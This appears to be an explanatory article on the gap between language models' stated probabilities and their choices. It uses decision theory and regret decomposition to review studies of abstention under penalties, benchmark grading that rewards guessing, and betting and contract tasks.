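# Why language models that predict well can still choose badly

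## How a prediction becomes a choice, and how each is scored

A large language model is a program that learns from a large amount of text to predict how a text continues. People now use these models to forecast events and to act for them, for instance by placing bets or operating software over many steps. The two uses draw on different abilities. A forecast is judged by how well it matches what happens, and a choice by how good its results are. The best choice depends on how bad each possible mistake would be as well as how likely each outcome is. A model can therefore estimate a probability accurately and still pick the wrong action, or pick the right action from a poor estimate.

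The first of these failures is informally called the "knowing-doing gap". Measuring it takes a little decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty.

### What a model predicts

The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that organisms carry "working models" of their surroundings and use them to test actions before taking them. AI researchers took up the idea under the name "world model" but have not agreed on a definition. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, separates two uses of the term. Some researchers mean a compressed representation that helps a system understand its present situation. Others mean a tool for simulating what happens next, and they judge it by the futures it generates. The team puts understanding first and restricts the term to the physical world. The predictive sense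 is more useful for questions about choice, and it need not be limited to the physical world. In this sense, a world model is what a model has learned that lets it predict outcomes, including those of its own actions.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by the Qwen Team at Alibaba, describes a "language world model" for software. The model takes the history of an interaction and the agent's next action, and predicts the text that the environment will return. If the action is to run a Python script, for example, the model might predict the error message that appears when the script runs out of memory. A policy, by contrast, takes the situation and returns an action. The team argues that an agent that can predict feedback before acting can in principle do at least as well as one that cannot. This holds only if the policy uses the prediction well, which having a world model does not guarantee.

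A language model's world model is inside the network, where outsiders cannot easily inspect it. But they can obtain a stated belief, which is the probability the language model outputs when someone asks for it.

### From a probability to an action

For example, a fruit grower must decide each evening whether to cover the crop against frost. Covering costs 1 unit in labour, and frost does 10 units of damage to an uncovered crop. A decision's score is how much more it costs than the best action for that night. Covering the crop scores 1 if no frost comes, leaving it uncovered scores 9 if frost does come (10 units of damage minus 1 unit of labour saved), and a correct decision scores 0.

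The standard rule for such a choice is to maximise expected utility, the average payoff of an action, weighting each outcome by its probability. With costs in place of payoffs, the same average is an expected loss, and the best action has the smallest one. Write p for the probability of frost, N for the cost of a needless action and M for the cost of a missed event. Covering is a mistake only if no frost comes, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × N. Holding off is a mistake only if frost does come, so its expected loss is p × M. Covering is at least as good when (1 − p) × N ≤ p × M, which rearranges to

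p ≥ N / (N + M).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, the probability at which the better action changes. It depends only on the ratio of the two costs, and for the grower it is 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.10. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives the same threshold for someone who loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by getting caught in the rain without one. Both people should take the precaution on many days when the bad outcome is unlikely.

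Suppose the true probability of frost tonight, meaning the best estimate the available evidence supports, is 0.12. Covering has an expected loss of 0.88 × 1 = 0.88, and holding off has an expected loss of 0.12 × 9 = 1.08. Regret is the expected payoff lost by taking the chosen action instead of the best available one, so a grower who holds off has a regret of 1.08 − 0.88 = 0.20.

The expected regret from choosing the wrong side is (N + M) times the distance between the true probability and the threshold, here 10 × 0.02 = 0.20. It is small when the true probability is close to the threshold. If the true probability had been 0.60, the expected regret from leaving the crop open would have been 5.00.

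Some decisions have more than two options. Adding a third, such as deferring to a specialist, creates two thresholds instead of one. A bettor has to choose how much to stake, and the standard formula for this is the Kelly rule.

### Three forecasters

A forecast also needs a score of its own. A proper scoring rule is a score for forecasts whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports its true probability, so that shading the number up or down can only hurt. The best-known example is the Brier score, which dates from 1950. It is the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes:

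Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (s − y)²

Here s is the stated probability of an event, y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and the sum runs over n events. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always says 0.50 scores 0.25.

The Brier score includes the randomness of outcomes. If an event has true probability q, the expected squared difference is (s − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is the forecaster's error, and the second is the randomness of the event, which no forecaster can remove. For tonight's frost, this second term is 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.1056. As Gopalan and Hu point out, someone who sees only outcomes cannot tell how much of a poor score comes from each term. This is one reason experimenters like to build artificial problems in which they know q.

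Now let three forecasters face the grower's decision, each with its own stated probability.

| Forecaster | Stated probability | Action | Own squared error | Expected Brier score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.08 | holds off | 0.0016 | 0.1072 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.40 | covers | 0.0784 | 0.1840 | 0 |
| C | 0.12 | holds off | 0 | 0.1056 | 0.20 |

Forecaster A is off by four percentage points, but that puts the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold, so A has a regret of 0.20. Forecaster B overstates the danger more than threefold, and its squared error is 49 times A's, but its regret is zero because 0.40 and 0.12 call for the same action. Forecaster C has the probability exactly right but leaves the crop unprotected, so its regret is also 0.20. The Brier score ranks C first and B last, although B has the lowest regret.

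### Splitting the regret

A and C lose the same amount for different reasons. More accurate forecasting would help A. It would do nothing for C, whose forecast is already perfect. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, express the difference as a sum. Let L(a, p) be the expected loss of action a when the probability is p, and let best(p) be the action with the smallest expected loss at that probability. With q the true probability, s the stated one and a the action actually taken:

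Regret = L(a, q) − L(best(q), q)

Belief loss = L(best(s), q) − L(best(q), q)

Optimisation residual = L(a, q) − L(best(s), q)

The last two lines add up to the first because L(best(s), q) cancels. Belief loss is the part of regret that comes from a wrong stated probability. It equals the regret of an agent that acts optimally on that probability. The optimisation residual is the part that comes from choosing an action that does not follow from the stated probability.

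At A's stated probability of 0.08, the best action is to hold off. Holding off costs 1.08 and covering costs 0.88, so A's belief loss is 0.20 and its residual is zero. At C's stated probability of 0.12, the best action is to cover, so C's belief loss is zero and the whole 0.20 is residual. B has no belief loss and no residual, even though its stated probability is badly wrong. An error in the stated probability produces belief loss only when it changes which action is best.

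The residual can also be negative. Suppose A says 0.08 and then covers the crop. Total regret is zero, because covering was right. Belief loss is still 0.20, because an agent acting on 0.08 would not have covered, so the residual must be −0.20 for the two to sum to zero. Sun and colleagues observe that this can happen when a model uses one belief for its decision and reports another. But an agent that covers out of habit would get the same residual on any night when covering happened to be right. Over many cases, positive and negative residuals offset each other, so the average can be near zero even when statements and actions often disagree.

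A related quantity, the belief-action gap, avoids the cancelling. It is the value lost when an agent's action is not the best one under its own estimated belief, or L(a, s) − L(best(s), s). The gap is never negative because both terms use the agent's own probability. For C it is 0.20, the same as the residual. It is also 0.20 for the version of A that covers after saying 0.08. Covering is the best action under the true probability, but at 0.08 it has an expected loss of 0.92, compared with 0.72 for holding off.

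Sun and colleagues apply the split to current models and then use it to design training. They divide each regret by the largest loss that a wrong action could cause in that problem, so the grower's 0.20 becomes 0.20 / 9, or about 0.02. They warn against comparing averages of these scaled regrets between tasks, because the average depends on how often the true probability falls near a threshold, and a low average may only mean that most of the decisions were easy.

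### One threshold or many

The Brier score ranks B last, even though B made the best decision, because the score averages over decisions that the grower does not face. Leonard Savage showed in 1971 that any proper scoring rule is equivalent to the expected payoff from a portfolio of yes-or-no decisions, a result that *Learning Against Nature* (2026) restates. The forecaster knows how the thresholds for these decisions are distributed, but not which decisions will come up.

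The Brier score weights all decision thresholds from 0 to 1 equally. If a needless action incurs a loss of t and a missed event a loss of 1 − t, then t is the threshold for acting. Sun and colleagues state that the squared error of a forecast equals twice the loss from acting on it, integrated over every t from 0 to 1. For example, if the event does not occur, a forecast of 0.40 leads to needless action at every threshold up to 0.40. Those losses integrate to 0.08, and twice that is 0.16, the square of 0.40.

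The ranking depends on the grower's threshold, because a stated probability leads to the wrong action only when the threshold lies between it and the true probability. For A, that range is 0.08 to 0.12, which includes the grower's threshold of 0.10. For B, it is 0.12 to 0.40, which is seven times as wide but doesn't include 0.10. If a neighbour with a different crop loses 2.5 from a needless cover and 7.5 from a missed frost, the neighbour's threshold is 0.25. B's forecast would lead the neighbour to cover when holding off was better, adding 1.30 to the expected cost. A's forecast would lead to the better choice. A weather service with thousands of customers whose thresholds it doesn't know should therefore prefer A, although B is better for this grower tonight.

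Other scores reflect other assumptions about thresholds, and *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) compares several. The logarithmic score penalises a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, which weights each threshold t by 1 / (t(1 − t)). A threshold of 0.01 then counts about 25 times as much as one of 0.50, which suits problems where one kind of error is far worse than the other. Plain accuracy, the share of yes-or-no predictions that come true, puts all its weight on 0.50 and so treats both errors as equally bad. A, B and C are equally accurate, since all three put frost below even odds. Most researchers nonetheless report accuracy. In a survey of 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024, Flores and colleagues found it in more than half of the papers at two of the conferences,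 and proper scoring rules in fewer than 15%.

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, give a case in which accuracy hides a difference between two ways of combining predictions. If two sources give an event probabilities of 0.3 and 0.8, averaging them yields 0.55 and multiplying their odds yields 0.63. Anyone with a decision threshold of 0.50 would act the same way on both results, but someone with a threshold of 0.60 would act differently on each.

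When the costs are known only roughly, Flores and colleagues propose averaging over a plausible range of thresholds. If the grower knows only that the threshold lies between 0.05 and 0.20, B still does worse than A on average, but by a factor of 4 instead of 49.

Calibration is a separate property, the agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies, so that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. Gopalan and Hu prove that someone who has only a perfectly calibrated forecast to go on can do no better than to treat it as the truth and apply the usual threshold. This result concerns the best use of the forecast, so it does not help C, who fails to use it. A calibrated forecast can also miss differences in risk. If A says 0.08 on a mixture of nights, half with a true probability of 0.04 and half with 0.12, A is calibrated and still loses 0.20 on each of the riskier nights.

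A forecaster who gives the long-run average every day is also calibrated, but tells people nothing new. Feng, Qian and Tang (2025), in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, compare this forecaster with a slightly miscalibrated rival in a place where it rains on half of all days. The first always says 50%. The rival correctly says 0% or 100% on 99% of days. On the other 1%, it says 49% when the true frequency is 51%, or 51% when it is 49%. No decision-maker does worse by following the rival, whatever is at stake, and many do better.

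### The probability a model acts on

The arithmetic so far assumes that the forecaster believes the probability it states, which may not hold for a language model. Experimenters usually ask for the probability in one conversation and the action in another, so that the first answer cannot influence the second. Nothing then forces the model to base its decision on the probability it stated. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) add in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that post-training, the training that developers apply after a model's initial training on text, may teach the model to state systematically distorted probabilities.

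Yamin and colleagues test this without needing to know the model's preferences. If a stated probability sums up everything the model knows about an outcome, then also knowing the model's action shouldn't help anyone predict that outcome. Suppose C says 0.12 on a hundred nights and covers the crop on some of them, and frost turns out to be more common on the nights when C covered. C must have had information that the stated probability left out. Yamin and colleagues ran the test on four medical diagnosis tasks with four model configurations, and the actions carried extra information in all sixteen combinations. Knowing the action as well as the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by an average of about 15% for Llama 4 Scout, a fairly small open model, and about 5% for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort.

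Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat a model's reported probability as a noisy reading of a hidden belief. They asked each model sixteen questions about each case, some requesting a probability and others a decision, and estimated the single degree of belief that best explained the answers. The reported probability alone gave over 90% of the full estimate's predictive performance for the best models, but much less for weak ones. The weaker models' effective thresholds also changed with the wording. When the prompt presented the choice as a bet, these models often acted only at a higher probability, even though the payoffs implied the same threshold. In the split of regret, such a shift would count as optimisation residual.

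Research on older models also provides evidence from inside the networks. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured both the confidence that GPT-4o and three other systems stated and the probability each assigned to its chosen answer when generating text. Each measure helped predict whether a model would decline to answer, even after controlling for the other. In Gemma 3 27B, the only model whose internal activity they altered directly, raising the confidence signal made the model decline less often. Decoding that activity indicated that both measures capture only part of a richer internal signal.

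For these reasons, Sun and colleagues treat the stated probability as an observable report and don't assume it is the model's real belief. The names of the two components call for the same caution, because a model that understands the risk perfectly but reports it badly will show belief loss. Forecaster C's residual is also ambiguous, since C may be unable to turn 0.12 into the right action or may have acted on a lower probability that it never reported. One way to find out is to give the probability in the question and ask only for the action. GPT-5.5 chose reliably in that test when Sun and colleagues let it reason first, which suggests a mismatch between its reports and its choices more than trouble with the costs.

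## Answering or abstaining when wrong answers are penalised

Quiz questions offer a simple test of whether a model takes the penalty for a wrong answer into account. The model may answer or abstain, and the experimenter sets the penalty. If the model also states its confidence in the answer, the experimenter can check whether its choice is consistent with that confidence and the penalty.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, built such a test and named it RiskEval. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses a penalty stated in the prompt. Write c for the model's confidence and λ for the penalty. The fruit grower's rule applies, with λ as the cost of acting wrongly and 1 as the cost of missing a chance, so the model should answer when

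c ≥ λ / (1 + λ).

At a penalty of 10, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. A model with a confidence of 0.8 should abstain, because answering has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2. The threshold is 0.09 for a penalty of 0.1 and 0.99 for a penalty of 100.

### Ten models, three question sets

Wang and colleagues tested ten models at penalties from 0.1 to 100. Most were small or fast versions, such as GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3 Flash, and none was a flagship model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions across many disciplines), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

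The models' abstention rates barely changed as the penalty for wrong answers rose. They still answered almost every question, even when the penalty was high enough that they should have abstained on most. Their stated confidence stayed flat too, as it should, because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right.

The researchers then measured policy consistency, the share of a model's choices to answer or abstain that were best given its stated confidence. Consistency was high at penalties up to 5, where a confident model should answer nearly everything, and fell sharply at penalties of 10 or more. They also calculated what each model would have scored if an outside rule had made the choice, answering only when the model's stated confidence reached the threshold.

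To compare penalties, the researchers divided each score by 1 + λ, so a correct answer earns 1 minus the threshold and a wrong one loses the threshold. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses this scaled version directly. At a threshold of 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. Abstaining on every question always scores zero. The table gives averages for two of the models at penalties of 10 or more. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

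| Question set | Model | Calibration error | Policy consistency | Scaled score, own choices | Scaled score, outside rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.50 | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5-mini | 0.58 | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.07 | 42% | −0.063 | 0.007 |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5-mini | 0.09 | 16% | −0.181 | 0.007 |
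| GSM8K | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.02 | 93% | 0.019 | 0.030 |
| GSM8K | GPT-5-mini | 0.02 | 71% | 0.003 | 0.022 |

### Were good beliefs wasted?

Wang and colleagues conclude that models often know how uncertain they are but fail to use this knowledge to decide sensibly when to answer. But the largest gains from the outside rule, 0.31 to 0.69 at high penalties, came on Humanity's Last Exam, where the models' confidence was poorly calibrated, with errors from 0.47 to 0.85. All ten models still scored below zero under the rule, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. Most of the rule's benefit came from making the models abstain more, and very little from picking out the questions they could answer.

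Measured against constant abstention, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 0.775. It would still have lost 0.462 by following its stated confidence, so roughly 60% of its loss was belief loss. GPT-5-nano lost 0.688 but would have lost only 0.004 by following its stated confidence, so almost all of its loss was optimisation residual. GPT-5-nano's confidence was badly calibrated, with an error of 0.48, but it averaged about 0.51, low enough to fall below the high thresholds, so it would still have led to the right action, as forecaster B's inaccurate estimate of frost did.

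GPQA Diamond is a fairer test of the claim because several models were reasonably well calibrated on it. GPT-5-mini's confidence averaged 0.86, and at high penalties only 16% of its choices were consistent with that confidence. Its scaled score was −0.181, which would mean losing about 2 points per question at a penalty of 10. Closing this gap between belief and action did not require better forecasting, but the rule raised the score only to 0.007, barely above the zero for never answering. Averaged over all penalties, the rule added 0.068 to GPT-5-mini's score and 0.020 to Gemini 3 Flash's.

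On GSM8K the models made few mistakes and the rule helped little. It slightly lowered GPT-5-nano's score because that model was underconfident. Only 2% of the model's choices at high penalties agreed with its stated confidence, but it scored 0.005 by answering anyway, compared with 0.002 under the rule. Its optimisation residual was negative, so low policy consistency does not always lower the score.

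RiskEval therefore gives strong evidence that these models did not adjust to the penalty, and weaker evidence that they failed to act on good beliefs. The prompt may have contributed, because it stated the scoring but asked for the model's "best answer" and a confidence level, without telling the model to maximise its score. Wang and colleagues also tested an added instruction to use confidence when deciding whether to abstain, and it made almost no difference.

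### Models that can do the sum

A model might ignore a penalty because it cannot calculate an expected score. To test this, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) gave six models released in 2024 four-option questions in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* and told them to score as high as possible. A random guess among four options breaks even when a correct answer earns three times what a wrong one loses, so a model should always answer if a correct answer earns 8 points and a wrong one loses 1. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 8, the model should answer only when its confidence is above 8/9, or about 0.89.

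The models sometimes answered when they should have refused and sometimes refused when they should have answered, but answering too much was the far bigger fault. In the most extreme condition, a correct answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so answering could never improve the score. Yet on GPQA questions, GPT-4o refused only 7% of the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro 6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 42%. When the payoffs favoured guessing at 8 to 1, the three still refused 3% to 6% of questions. Refusals rose somewhat with the penalty, most clearly for Claude, so these models adjusted to it more than the ones in RiskEval did.

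Wu and colleagues then gave the models a task that required no knowledge, a choice of four boxes, one of which held a prize, with the same payoffs. The three models refused 93% to 99% of the time when opening a box would lose on average. For a later version of *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, the team also read samples of the models' written reasoning. Of 100 responses to the science questions, 4 calculated an expected value, all correctly, compared with 95 of 100 responses to the boxes. In one response to a science question, a model gave its confidence as 0.95 and then argued that a penalty of 8 was too great to risk, although at that confidence answering had an expected score of 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55.

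If models can do the calculation but rarely start it, splitting up the task might help. Wu and colleagues asked models for an answer, then their confidence in it, then a decision given both, using a separate prompt for each step. With a penalty of 8, this raised the average score on GPQA from −3.47 to −1.31, on a scale where 1 means every answer is correct. GPT-4o's score rose from −3.21 to −0.05. Putting the same three steps into a single prompt did not consistently improve scores.

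On GPQA, the gain again came mostly from answering less, since refusing every question would have scored zero. The results on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, are more impressive because GPT-4o's score rose from 0.16 to 0.48, which it could not have reached by refusing everything. Separate prompts also tended to improve the models' accuracy and calibration, so the gains did not come entirely from the final decision step. When the payoffs favoured guessing, the method lowered average scores slightly because it gave models more opportunities to refuse.

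Models trained to reason at length before answering had the same difficulty. On GPQA, with a penalty of 8 for wrong answers, using separate prompts raised o3-mini's score from −1.74 to −0.52 and DeepSeek-R1's from −1.41 to −0.23. Both models are now old, and the comparison covers only high-risk payoffs on one question set.

### A line of wording against a change of stakes

A model may abstain often without taking the stakes into account. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, distinguished frequent abstention from sensitivity to the stakes by varying the stated threshold and the wording independently. The main experiment used twelve versions of four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters), taken from successive stages of post-training. The prompt stated the threshold and offered partial credit for abstaining. At a threshold of 0.75, for example, an abstention earned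 three quarters of the credit for a correct answer.

Adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate at that threshold from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should make models abstain more, but it lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. Limited room to rise could explain the lack of an increase only with the line, where abstention was already above 90%.

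Moon also gave the models the probability that their answer was correct and asked only whether to submit it. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the twelve models averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when these two judged their own answers, with the "I abstain" line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points. As with the four boxes, the models' response to a probability in an isolated problem did not carry over to ordinary questions.

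Kumaran and colleagues found that larger models were more responsive. In their last experiment, the prompt told GPT-4o and three other models to choose an answer, rate their confidence in it, and give the answer only if their confidence exceeded a stated threshold. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but their behaviour was still far from optimal. Moon notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%, even though the questions had four options and a random guess would have been right 25% of the time. Kumaran's prompt spelled out the procedure, while RiskEval left models to work it out from a penalty, which may explain part of the difference between their results. Moon also gave models the threshold directly, but most of those models were much smaller.

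Taking the decision away from the model removes the optimisation residual but leaves any error in the confidence estimates, so an outside rule needs accurate estimates to work. The rule Moon tested used each model's own estimate of the probability that its answer was correct, recalibrated on questions with known answers. At a threshold of 0.5, it answered 46% of questions and clearly beat the "I abstain" line, which led models to answer only 7%. At 0.75, the two were about equal. When Moon calibrated the rule on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied it to PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, it did worse at 0.75 than never answering.

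### When some errors cost more than others

A fixed penalty is the same for a wrong drug dose and a slip in a practice algebra problem. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 15,000 questions its own penalty for a wrong answer. Several language models were shown the questions in groups of four and picked the one where a mistake would have the most serious consequences and the one where it would have the least serious. A statistical model turned these judgments into penalties. On a sample of 1,500 questions, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with one from 25 human annotators.

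Half of the questions have answers. The other half call for a refusal, for example because they rest on a false premise or leave out necessary information. A correct answer or a justified refusal earns 1 point, and an error loses that question's cost, L. Refusing an answerable question also has a cost, C, because the user must look for help elsewhere. A model facing an answerable question should therefore answer when c − (1 − c) × L ≥ −C, which gives

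c ≥ (L − C) / (1 + L).

Lei and colleagues set C, the penalty for refusing, at 2. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 10, the threshold for answering is then 8/11, or about 0.73, compared with 0.91 when there is no penalty for refusing.

The evaluation covered 20 models, including some from 2026, with extended reasoning turned off. The overall score, UtilityAUC, runs from 0 for the worst possible result to 1 for the best. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest accuracy on answerable questions, 75%, but its UtilityAUC was only 0.730, slightly below the older GPT-5 at 0.735. Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 62% of those questions correctly but had the highest UtilityAUC, 0.823. It refused 92% of the questions that models should refuse, compared with 62% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and avoided more of the heavily penalised errors.

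Turning on reasoning did not reliably help the four models that Lei and colleagues compared. It raised all four models' accuracy on answerable questions, but also made them answer more of the questions they should have refused. The net effect for GPT-5.6 Luna was a gain, from 0.699 to 0.732 at the highest reasoning setting, while MiMo V2.5 fell from 0.748 to 0.691.

These scores mix several abilities. A model has to detect that a question is flawed, assess how serious an error would be, and estimate its own chance of being right. The main comparison doesn't record that last estimate, so the scores cannot show whether a model had a poor estimate or used a good one badly. The ranking is fairly stable for values of C from 0.5 to 4, but from 8 upwards it begins to shift towards models that answer more.

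Lei and colleagues came closer to separating belief from choice in a smaller comparison of five models. They kept the responses fixed and ranked them by stated confidence, instead of only placing answers ahead of refusals. This raised UtilityAUC by 0.03 to 0.07 for all five models. Stated confidence therefore contained useful information that was missing from the models' decisions to answer or refuse.

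A general hint that they could refuse to answer raised the scores of all four models tested, by 0.07 to 0.13. An instruction to consider the risk of each question before answering led to a higher score than the hint for DeepSeek V4 Flash, but lower scores for the other three.

### Why training might favour guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute models' habit of answering instead of abstaining to the way developers grade them. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. Because wrong answers carry no penalty, the confidence threshold for answering is zero, and even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Developers use such scores to choose data, training methods and finished models, so over time they favour models that guess.

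Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) develop the argument in two stages in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The first concerns the initial training on text, where a model can learn spelling from regular patterns but can't work out a stranger's birthday that way. Under simplified assumptions, they show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions, which is why OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* stresses that false answers are not inevitable. In the second stage, they argue that accuracy-based grading discourages abstaining.

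On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers nearly everything and gets more than three quarters wrong. It still has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstains often and makes far fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues ran an experiment on four models that were at or near the frontier in late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5). Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This cut errors for all four but also reduced the number of correct answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method.

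The argument shows convincingly that the usual grading rewards guessing. It is less clear how much of the insensitivity to penalties this explains, because none of these experiments compares models trained under different grading schemes. RiskEval's models behaved as the argument predicts, answering as if errors carried no penalty. Moon's models fit less well. They failed to connect their choice with the threshold, but they had no fixed tendency to answer, since one added line made them abstain on nine questions in ten.

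Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics" as a remedy, in which each question comes with its scoring rule. They tried this on the same four models, offering credit for abstaining instead of a penalty for errors. The two are equivalent; for example, a penalty of 3 and a credit of 0.75 both give a threshold of 0.75. According to Moon's account of the results, all four models abstained more as the threshold rose, so they responded to the stakes. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they all scored lower than they would have by never answering, so their accuracy on the questions they answered was below the threshold. Either overconfidence or a failure to act on well-judged confidence could produce this result. None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026.

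Some benchmarks already penalise wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 factual questions and scores models from −100 to 100, with zero for a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones. This removes the reward for wild guessing, but researchers cannot tell from a single penalty whether a model adapts to different penalties. At a threshold of 0.5, Moon's small models with the "I abstain" line answered 7% of questions, got 82% of those right and scored slightly above zero. They looked suitably cautious, and only testing at a second threshold showed that they were not taking the penalty into account.

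## Whether choices follow the probabilities a model reports

Researchers have also compared models' stated probabilities with their choices in other decisions, such as bets and medical diagnoses. Some find that models make sensible choices based on bad estimates, while others find that the choices contradict the estimates.

### Paid tasks that a model may fail

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered language models contracts to write short Python programs. A correct program earned $1, an incorrect one cost $1, and declining was free. For each contract, the model gave its chance of success and then accepted or declined. Each model went through 512 sequences of nine contracts. Earlier offers, decisions and results stayed in the conversation, so a model could learn from its failures. Its instructions were to maximise profit and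 to take particular note of contracts it had accepted and failed.

A success earned as much as a failure cost, so the decision threshold was 0.5. Half of the contracts came from tasks that the models had all solved beforehand, and half from tasks that they had all failed. A model that accepted everything would break even on average, as would one that declined everything. A model that accepted only the contracts it could complete would earn an average of $0.50 per contract.

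All the models were overconfident. Even at the ninth contract, they put their chance of success above 50% on average. GPT-4.1's estimates hardly changed with experience, and its profit stayed close to zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered its estimates somewhat but became much more selective. By the fifth offer it accepted only about half of the contracts, and its profit rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end.

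These models became only slightly better at predicting which tasks they could do. They earned more mainly because they declined more often. A model that accepts every task gains nothing from predicting which ones are harder. If it accepts 70% of the tasks it can do and 30% of those it can't, it earns 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.3 = $0.20 per contract.

Barkan and colleagues then checked whether the decisions followed the stated chances. For each model, they found the probability cut-off that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones, allowing it to vary with the money earned so far. These cut-offs reproduced nearly all of the decisions. The researchers conclude that the models chose approximately rationally given their estimates and that overconfidence caused the poor results, which means that most of the regret was belief loss, in the terms used earlier.

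However, the best-fitting cut-offs were above 0.5 for every model. A model with a cut-off of 0.75 behaves as if losing a dollar were three times as bad as gaining one is good, since 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 × 3. This risk aversion is reasonable in general, but these models were told to maximise profit. The higher cut-offs probably helped them, because their estimates were inflated and a cut-off of 0.5 would have led them to accept more contracts that they would fail. In that case, their optimisation residual was negative and offset part of the belief loss.

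The evidence for rational choice is also weaker than it looks. If a model accepts 95% of contracts, a cut-off of zero, which accepts every contract, matches 95% of its decisions whatever chances it stated. The models gave the chance and the decision in a single short reply, with extended reasoning turned off. They rarely contradicted a number they had just written, but the experiment doesn't show that the number caused the decision.

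The overconfidence is well supported. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten models up to 70 steps to repair real software and asked for the chance of success after each step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Models that reasoned at length were no better than the others. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents succeeded on 22% of tasks but predicted success on 77%. On contracts like Barkan's, a 77% chance of success would earn $0.54 on average and a 22% chance would lose $0.56, so an agent that followed such estimates perfectly would lose money.

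Stated confidence may predict a model's behaviour better than it predicts whether the model is right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) compares the two using the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen case of one kind gets a higher number than a randomly chosen case of the other kind. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o's numerical confidence scored 0.60 for predicting correct answers and 0.82 for predicting abstentions. For Qwen 3 235B, the scores were 0.62 and 0.90. The probabilities that the two models assigned to their answers when generating text predicted correctness better, scoring 0.74 and 0.73, so they contained information about accuracy that the stated confidence left out. On the harder MMLU-Pro questions, Gemma 3 27B's numerical confidence predicted neither correctness nor abstention.

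### Bets that contradict forecasts

*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Barkan and colleagues. Pal and colleagues asked seven models for probabilities on 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all opened after the models' training data ended. In a separate conversation, they showed each model the market's probability and asked it to bet. If the market gives an event a 45% chance, a forecaster who thinks the chance is 60% should bet on it, and one who thinks it is 30% should bet against it.

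Each model bet on the side favoured by its own forecast at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet against their forecasts in most cases. When the researchers changed the instructions about risk, each model still chose the same side about 90% of the time, so the bets were not random.

The strongest models could apply the rules of such a market. When Pal and colleagues offered bets on a fair coin at a market probability of 25% or 75%, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash all bet the ideal amount on the right side. But a fair coin doesn't test for one likely error, backing the more probable outcome instead of the underpriced one. If a model's estimate for an event is 60% and the market probability is 80%, the model should bet against the event, even though the event is more likely than not by its own estimate.

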